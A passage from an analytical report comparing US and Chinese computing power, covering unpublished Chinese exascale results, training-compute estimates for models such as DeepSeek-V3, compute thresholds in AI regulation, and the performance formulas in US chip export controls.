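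That allows a rough guess at OceanLight's unpublished HPCG score. The test's main step needs about four bytes from memory per operation, so memory would limit each chip to 77 gigaflop/s and the whole machine to about 7 petaflop/s. TaihuLight reached about a third of its own memory limit. If OceanLight did equally well, it would score around 2.4 petaflop/s, somewhat less than Summit did in 2018. A machine that was exascale on LINPACK could thus have been no faster than a three-year-old American one on work that depends on memory. But the guess assumes similar software and could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

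### Why China stopped submitting

China seems to have begun withholding results before either round of new bans. The South China Morning Post's June 2019 article *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* cited unnamed sources who said Chinese decision-makers had kept a new Sugon machine of more than 200 petaflop/s off that month's list to avoid aggravating the trade dispute. The sources also said it was more than 50 per cent faster than the best American machines. That comparison is doubtful. Summit, the fastest American machine, ran at 148.6 petaflop/s on LINPACK but had a peak of 200, so if the Chinese figure was also a peak, the two machines were about level.

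In 2022 a Chinese scientist involved in the work told the same newspaper that the research institutions had "halted indefinitely" their submissions because of trade frictions. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reported that the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, had argued that companies that did well on the list might face American sanctions.

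Dongarra gave much the same explanation, though his certainty varied. In 2022 he said he knew the machines existed but that without benchmark runs "their performance remains a mystery". After a workshop in Beijing in 2023 he said China might have three exascale machines, more than any other country, and speculated that taking first place might prompt the United States to restrict technology further (Ling, *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit (Tom's Hardware, *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*).

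Dongarra said in 2023 that the Chinese machines had "not run the benchmarks", but The Next Platform and Kahaner had both reported LINPACK results for them two years earlier. He may have meant official runs. Otherwise, one side was misinformed. Outsiders cannot check the reported speeds as they can check Tianhe-2's, because neither the problem sizes nor the running times are public.

Fear of sanctions is still the most convincing explanation. US officials had cited exascale leadership when imposing sanctions in 2019, so a published exascale result could plausibly have been used as evidence for more. Withholding results did not protect Wuxi or Phytium, however, as both were sanctioned in 2021 without having published one. Other motives may have played a part. The Next Platform's sources suspected that China did not want to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, an American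 exascale machine then under construction. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) noted the industry's interest in whether Chinese supercomputers used chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, a sensitive question to which a full submission would have drawn attention.

The withdrawal was gradual. In June 2022 China still had 173 systems on the list, the most of any country, against 126 in the United States. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, told the South China Morning Post that some Chinese universities were still sending in results. By June 2023 the United States led by 150 to 134. China's total had fallen from its high of 227 because old machines dropped off as the performance needed to make the list rose, and few new ones replaced them. Even so, its computing power had almost certainly grown. No new Chinese system then appeared until LineShine in June 2026, according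 to The Standard's *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* (2026).

### What Frontier's title established

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, took first place on the TOP500 in May 2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s on LINPACK, becoming the first exascale system on the list. Much of the press called it the world's first exascale computer. The result showed that the United States had a machine that could sustain more than 10^18 FP64 operations a second through a full test, and that its owners were willing to publish the run.

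The list could not show that no other country had reached exascale earlier, because it contains only what owners submit. If the reports from 2021 are right, China had two exascale machines fourteen months before Frontier's listing, and one of them, Tianhe-3, at 1.3 exaflop/s, was faster than Frontier. Tianhe-3 would still have been ahead a year later, when Frontier's score rose to 1.194. By then the list's official text, which WRAL TechWire reproduced, described Frontier more carefully as "the first US system" to exceed one exaflop/s.

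### The forecast for 2020

In 2020 China led the United States on the published list only in the number of systems, although many participants at the 2016 NSA–DOE meeting had suggested that it could lead in supercomputing as early as that year. Much of its lead in systems consisted of commercial clusters running on Intel chips. At the end of 2019 the US machines Summit and Sierra held the top two places, and the United States had a larger share of total speed than China. In 2020 first place went to Fugaku, a Japanese machine.

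The forecasters were closer to right if unpublished results are counted. They had relied partly on China's exascale plans, which China largely kept to. TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities* reported that the director of the Jinan centre expected the Sunway system in the second half of 2020 or the first half of 2021, and the reported LINPACK run was in March 2021. The result also met the usual definition of exascale, which is stricter than China's own target. In 2016 Dongarra had given target dates of 2020 for China and 2023 for the United States. China's actual lead was probably a little over one year, because it was a few months late and the United States about a year early.

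Reaching exascale first falls well short of the leadership the participants had in mind, which included people, applications and technology. Their forecast also applied only if nothing changed, and Washington then paid for Summit, Sierra and Frontier. On the evidence available, China was probably first to exascale and ahead in designing its own processors for such machines, while the United States was ahead on memory-intensive work and had stronger chip suppliers and far more computing power in its companies' data centres. Relying on the TOP500 alone would have meant overrating China in 2017 and underrating it in 2021.

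## 2018–2026: Training compute as the measure of AI strength

While Chinese centres kept their fastest machines off the TOP500, people who compared the two countries' AI turned to training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train one model. Training means showing the model text or images and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Outsiders can estimate training compute without a benchmark run if they know roughly how large a model is and how much data its developer used.

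### OpenAI's chart of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) brought training compute to wide attention. It plotted the largest training runs since 2012, from AlexNet, which recognised images, to AlphaGo Zero, which played Go. The compute used in these runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, as the power of chips roughly did, it would have grown sevenfold, so developers must have been using far more chips or running them for far longer.

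Training compute was measured in petaflop/s-days. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* explains this unit as 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, which is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Policy analysts soon used the trend in training compute in their own work, and Georgetown University's *AI and Compute* repeated the 3.4-month doubling time in its analysis of how long computing power could keep driving AI progress.

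The trend OpenAI had described in "AI and Compute" had broken by 2021. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on an online forum, found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once since 2018, when OpenAI's rate implied about ten doublings. Part of the problem was that OpenAI's chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used so much more computation than its contemporaries that Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, excludes it from its own trends as an outlier. Epoch AI later estimated that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months.

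### Two estimates for DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full details of its DeepSeek-V3 model, so the model's training compute can be estimated with both standard methods.

The first method counts operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters in use × tokens.

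V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pre-training, the main stage of training, used 14.8 trillion tokens.

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- With all 671 billion parameters the answer would be 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

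The correct total is about 5,000 times the number of operations in Tianhe-2's five-hour LINPACK run, though DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, which is less precise than the FP64 that Tianhe-2 used.

The second method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed that goes to useful arithmetic. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

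1. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. That is 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
2. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* takes the H800's peak as 1.5 × 10^15 FP8 operations a second. At full speed the cluster would have done 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. At 23 per cent utilisation, the total is again 3.3 × 10^24.

The two answers are not independent, because Epoch AI calculated the 23 per cent utilisation by dividing the first answer by the cluster's peak output. The calculation is still a useful check on DeepSeek's honesty, since a utilisation above 100 per cent would have been impossible and one of 80 or 90 per cent very suspicious. Counting all 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later stages of training, raises the total to 3.4 × 10^24, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database.

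Utilisation was low because moving data slowed the chips, which is also why machines do badly on HPCG. Each token goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts are on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that, without optimisation, the first of several such transfers alone would have kept the cluster's network busy for 11 days. DeepSeek's engineers ran communication and arithmetic at the same time and put experts that were often used together on neighbouring chips.

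*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a more independent check. Its general formulas for the training compute of language models predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's size, close to what DeepSeek reported.

Training compute is rarely this easy to estimate. An outsider who knew only DeepSeek's chips and hours, and guessed 40 per cent utilisation, would have overestimated the total by 75 per cent. When developers publish too little for either method, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, according to its account of models above 10^25 FLOP. It did this for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when comparing China with the rest of the world. These estimates assume that compute produces capability, so they cannot be used to show that it does.

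### American and Chinese training runs

Epoch AI compared the ten largest Chinese language models to date with the ten largest from elsewhere at each point in time, using data to January 2025. Since late 2021, the training compute of the leading Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year, against 4.8-fold for the others. At its own rate, China would have needed about two years to reach the level others had already reached, which implies a gap of roughly eight times. A different trend line gave 3.5-fold growth for China, which would have needed a year and a half to reach that level.

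Epoch AI also publishes training totals beside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These are some of its estimates for models of 2023 to 2025:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 139 |
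| Grok 3 | United States | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |
| GPT-5 | United States | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | Sep 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |

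The American lead looks very large when measured by training compute. Grok 4 used 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max, the Chinese model that used the most in the table. The models' scores are much closer. DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 using about a ninetieth as much training compute, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 using less than a seventh as much.

The estimates are also least certain for the leading American models. Chinese companies mostly release their models' weights, the trained parameters, so analysts can see how large the models are. Epoch AI gives no total for the training compute of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, all from late 2025. As of mid-2026, its largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, then a year old. Larger runs may well have taken place in secret. The TOP500 had a similar gap after China stopped submitting systems, but the missing entries here are mostly American.

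The same gap affects national totals. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributed more than half of known large models to the United States and a quarter to China. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* added up the estimates by country to August 2026 and found that the two accounted for nearly all the training compute in the database. He warns that this result describes a selection of models and does not measure a country's full investment or capability.

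### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many expensive chips. Much of the commentary relied on a figure from the V3 report, $5.576 million, which people took to be the cost of matching the best American companies.

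DeepSeek calculated its training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its report warned that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also left out staff and the cost of building a cluster. The total number of chips DeepSeek owned is disputed.

*DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with the cost of training a single American model, which was the right comparison. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but Anthropic was raising billions because it also had to run experiments, gather data and pay staff. Comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole budget made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more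 efficient than it was.

Final training runs are a small part of the work of developing AI models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists the work that comes before them, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and training models that are never released. It draws on data from OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Three companies are too few to tell whether companies following the leaders need fewer experiments. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its spending to final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not.

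Epoch AI found no evidence for some sceptics' claim that DeepSeek had hidden its real costs, and thought the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for such a model. Comparing only the final runs also shows a substantial saving. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip, 11 times V3's total, and performed comparably or worse. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* described V3 as extremely good for each FLOP used.

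But DeepSeek's V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, the model people usually compared it with, and every lab's methods had improved in the meantime. Epoch AI's best guess was that the company was still about six months behind American companies in software efficiency.

The same kind of figure appeared again in September 2025, when a paper in *Nature* reported that training DeepSeek's R1 cost $294,000. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that this excluded the cost of training V3, the model R1 started from.

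In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, a Chinese start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, which early assessments put level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* described new doubts about the value of the American compute advantage. SemiAnalysis's claim held, since K3 did not reach the frontier, but limited compute had not left China far behind.

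### How far Chinese models lag

American developers have made every leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Later estimates mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is not quite the same comparison, since it ignores Chinese models whose weights are private, but the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese. In Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison, they had been an average of four months behind closed models since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of three months from October 2025, so the gap had not closed over the winter.

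In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on 3 December 2026 with a different index. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

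Kimi's lag behind Fable 5.1 depends on which release date is used. Raschka put it at 64 days, counting to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had already opened the model to paying users on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on another index that day, ahead of every American model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

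The estimated lag also depends on the skill tested. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the best open-weight model for computer security, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into their training data. If so, estimates that rely on public benchmarks overrate Chinese models. American labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer than these estimates.

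Measured in time, the gap in training compute is much longer than even the longest of these recent lags. GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B Thinking came out within two weeks of each other, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5 used 14 times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, that is about 20 months of growth, while the average lag in capability was seven months. An analyst who went by training compute alone would have underrated China by about a year. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate "speculative", but even if the true total were half as large, the compute gap would still be about 14 months.

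### Why the total predicts less than it seems to

Better algorithms explain part of the difference. Besides using a mixture of experts, DeepSeek compressed the data its model keeps about earlier text and trained in FP8. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies had turned to such methods because they lacked chips and capital. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, went further and credited Chinese labs with advances that had become industry standards. But American labs can use the same methods on more chips, so efficiency lets Chinese labs stay close without necessarily catching up.

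Reinforcement learning adds work after pre-training. To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek had it answer batches of problems many times over, scored the answers and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely. Epoch AI estimated the cost from the number of steps, problems, answers and tokens:

- 8,000 steps × 1,024 problems × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens is about 2.1 trillion tokens.
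- Writing and then learning from each token takes about 8 operations for each of 37 billion parameters in use, which gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is less than a fifth of the pre-training total, and the change brought the model level with o1. The estimate takes its batch sizes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and Epoch AI warned that the true figure could easily be half as large.

A reasoning model uses more computation to answer each question. If it writes ten times as much before answering, it uses roughly ten times the computation, while its training total stays the same. Developers can also have a model attempt a problem repeatedly and keep the best answer. A country with many chips can do more of both, and an estimate of training compute would not reflect this advantage.

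Moonshot, one of the most efficient Chinese companies, did not think this second kind of computation was enough, and it bet on more training compute. In Kimi K3's technical report, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued that open developers had moved fast on reinforcement learning and run-time work but had barely increased the size of their models, and that the gap to closed models would widen as a result. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3.

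Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and ability. The developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains abilities without the compute used to develop them counting towards its own total. In making R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 800,000 worked examples, most of them generated by an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model. By the six-operations rule, this took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, under a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning in general at less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute.

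DeepSeek learned from its own model in that case. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. If the accusation is right, the Chinese training totals leave out work that American companies paid for. Reuters reported in November that, according to one US official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

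Outsiders cannot easily settle how much Chinese models rely on distilling American ones, because they see neither the companies' data nor the agencies' evidence. Kimi K3's results count somewhat against the strongest version of the claim, that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and Arena's chief executive told The Information that the result challenged that idea. The leaderboard does not rule out distillation, because a distilled model can sometimes outscore its teacher models on one test, for example by combining what it learned from several of them.

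### Training totals in law

Governments had meanwhile written training compute into their AI rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted the following year, set a threshold of 10^25, above which developers have extra duties, such as evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that influential Chinese scholars have also proposed compute thresholds.

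President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. A few days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security had published the AI diffusion rule, which set 10^26 operations as the threshold for requiring a licence to export a closed model's weights. In May, before exporters had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. R1, at 4.0 × 10^24 operations, would have fallen below both the European and the American thresholds.

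Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models, had predicted trouble of this kind in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main objection was that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small models were overtaking much larger ones; Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Without a way to predict which abilities would appear at which scale, she argued, governments could not know where to set a threshold, and none had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

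She also thought the rules were too vague about what counts as an operation. The 2023 order counted an FP8 operation the same as an FP64 one, although the US export formula of the 1990s had given less weight to operations on shorter numbers. She recommended combining a threshold that is adjusted to each year's models with other measures of risk.

Hooker observed in July 2024 that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025. Epoch expected about 30 models to have done so by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Legislators therefore face the same problem as export officials in the 1990s, who had to keep raising the limit on computer speed.

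Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they defend the figure as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. Training compute suits that purpose because it correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than the other inputs. They call it one tool among many and want regulators to test what models can do as well. EU law already allows for this. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that a distilled model could stay below 10^25 operations, but officials may still classify it as high-impact based on benchmarks and other indicators.

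Hooker's objections matter more when training compute is used to rank countries. A regulator who wrongly flags a model can test it and clear it, and a filter that is wrong by a factor of three still catches most of the largest models. But a factor of three equals about eight months of growth in training compute at the recent rate, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. Heim and Koessler suggest studying "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. This would allow a fairer comparison of Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but it requires knowing how efficient each lab's methods are, and the leading American companies now publish very little about theirs.

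## 2022–2026: Chip performance formulas in US export law

Since October 2022 the United States has used the speed of AI chips to decide which ones companies may sell to China. Chip makers publish these speeds, whereas outsiders often have to guess how much computation went into an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the test several times, twice after Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, released a chip that narrowly passed it.

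### The test of October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell China any chip that met two conditions:

1. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Traffic between the chip and its working memory did not count.

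Nvidia's two leading AI chips at the time met both criteria. The A100 does 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The newer H100 does 989 trillion, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. BIS was to deny by default any application to sell such a chip to China.

Officials seem to have based the limits on Nvidia's A100. Its score was 4 per cent over the first threshold, and its links ran at exactly the second, 600 gigabytes a second. Six weeks before issuing the limits, officials had told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, the H100 or any future chip roughly equal to the A100 in speed and links.

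Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter numbers. The A100 does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, twice its FP16 rate, but both formats score 4,992. If formats give different scores, the exporter must use the highest. This raises the scores of AI chips, which have special circuits for multiplying matrices of short numbers. In FP64 the A100 does only 9.7 trillion operations a second, which would score 621.

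Adjusted peak performance, the 2006 export formula, had the opposite bias because it ignored short numbers. OceanLight, one of China's unlisted exascale machines, uses a processor that does about 14 trillion FP64 operations a second, which scores about 900 on the 2022 chip test. If an American company had made that processor, the test would not have stopped it from selling thousands of them to China, but separate rules on supercomputers and listed organisations would have blocked the sales.

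BIS told exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, excluding speeds that depended on skipping multiplications by zero. Some chips skip these multiplications, and their makers advertise double the speed for data that is half zeros. The H100's brochure lists 1,979 trillion FP16 operations a second for such data.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. The A800, announced in November 2022, had the same arithmetic speed and memory as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes a second. Neither new chip met the second condition, so Nvidia could sell both to China without a licence.

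Slower chip-to-chip links reduce performance most when a developer splits a model among many chips, though programmers can partly work around them, as DeepSeek's programmers did with its H800s. When BIS revised the rule in 2023, it concluded that some chips below the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### When a cluster becomes a supercomputer

The 2022 rule also controlled supercomputers, which it defined as systems with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume holds 400 racks of the size BIS used as an example, 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high. Anyone who knew that a chip, server or other listed item was going into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the item alone would not have required one.

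Nvidia's published speeds show how many chips reach the limit:

| Chip | FP64 (trillion/s) | Chips for 100 petaflop/s | FP32 (trillion/s) | Chips for 200 petaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 9.7 | 10,310 | 19.5 | 10,257 |
| H100 | 34 | 2,942 | 67 | 2,986 |

Very few machines had reached 100 petaflop/s in FP64 by 2022. Tianhe-2A, with a peak of 95, would have fallen just short. But a cluster of about 3,000 H100s reaches that speed, and clusters of that size are moderate for AI, so the legal definition of a supercomputer soon covered machines that would not have been called supercomputers a few years earlier. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 was still below it. Its 2,048 H800s could do about 137 petaflop/s in FP32, short of the required 200, and Nvidia had cut the H800's FP64 speed to almost nothing.

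The volume limit leaves a loophole for slower chips. To stay under 100 petaflop/s of FP64 in every block of 400 racks, an operator can put at most 250 teraflop/s in each rack. That allows seven H100s, one fewer than a standard server holds, so in practice an H100 cluster can hardly avoid the definition. But three A100 servers in a rack come to 233 teraflop/s in FP64 and 468 in FP32, each under the limit for its format. Read literally, the rule would let a Chinese company build an A100 cluster of any size at that density.

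Companies objected that the threshold was easy to reach and that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a machine past it after the sale. BIS kept the definition in its 2023 revision. It answered that exporters were responsible for what they knew, and that it would keep adding supercomputer operators to the Entity List. It also confirmed that processors joined by Ethernet counted as one machine, which they had not under the earlier speed formulas.

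BIS expected few applications under the supercomputer rule, about five a year, compared with 1,600 for the chips and related items.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, BIS announced a revision that covered the A800 and H800. It said in its press release (BIS (2023)) that the revision dropped the test on links between chips. The full text, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is inconsistent on this point. BIS wrote in a reply to one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the new definition of a controlled chip does not include it.

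BIS also gave the score its current name, total processing performance (TPP), and rewrote the instructions for calculating it. Exporters had complained that "operation" was undefined, and BIS agreed that the old wording was ambiguous. The new method counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each step counts as two operations, and TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. The A100 and H100 have the same scores under both methods.

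The second new figure was performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. The H100 has an area of 814 and a density of 19.4. The rule combined the two figures in two tiers:

| Tier | A data-centre chip falls in it if |
|---|---|
| Upper: licence needed, denial presumed | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more |
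| Lower: exporter notifies BIS, which can object within 25 days | TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and density is 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 3.2 to 5.92 |

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800. But each would still need a licence, because its area would also be a quarter as large and its density would stay at 19.4. Ten equal pieces would each have a TPP of 1,582 and escape both tiers, but a buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows the work.

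Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored about 5,300. The company made a version for China that scored about 4,700.

### The H20

Nvidia's next AI chip for China, the H20, used the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic units switched off. It does 148 trillion FP16 operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the lower tier's first limit of 2,400. Dividing the TPP by the area gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the second limit would have applied. The density test therefore worked to some extent, since Nvidia had to use as much silicon as in an H100 to provide about a seventh of the computing speed.

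But the 2023 rule did not limit memory or links, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

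The value of that memory depends on how the buyer uses the chip. Training a large model takes a great deal of arithmetic, and judged by TPP, a company would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100. In practice it might need somewhat fewer, because the H20's memory and links would leave its arithmetic circuits idle less often than the H100's.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is different. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter in use from memory. Take a model of 70 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, which fills 70 gigabytes, and a single user:

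- Each token needs 70 gigabytes of reading and about 140 billion operations.
- The H20's memory can deliver the parameters 4,000 ÷ 70, or 57, times a second. Its arithmetic could keep up with about 2,100 tokens a second.
- The H100's memory can deliver them 48 times a second. Its arithmetic could keep up with about 14,000.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast both chips generate text, so the H20 is about 19 per cent faster than the H100 despite having a seventh of its total processing performance (TPP). SemiAnalysis similarly estimated in November 2023 that the H20 would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100.

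That is the H20's best case. A company that serves many people at once can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users, so arithmetic speed matters more. In this example, an H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and an H100 at about 295. Reading a long question also takes a lot of arithmetic, since the chip can process all the question's tokens together. But the chip has to store and reread data about each user's earlier text, and users in a batch can't share that data, so memory remains important in long conversations and long chains of reasoning.

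### Memory enters the rules

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in nearly all leading AI chips. It required a licence for stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre they cover, a threshold that every kind then in production exceeded. The rule mainly affected Chinese companies such as Huawei, which designed their own AI processors and had bought the memory abroad. It did not affect the H20, because BIS judged memory already packaged with a processor by the processor's score.

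The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, extended licensing to most of the world and set export limits in TPP. It would have given most countries a national allowance of 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s, but BIS abandoned it in May.

In April 2025, US officials told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. The H20 does about 44 trillion FP32 operations a second, so roughly 4,500 of them would meet the legal definition of a supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

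The administration reversed itself in July and promised to grant licences. In August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

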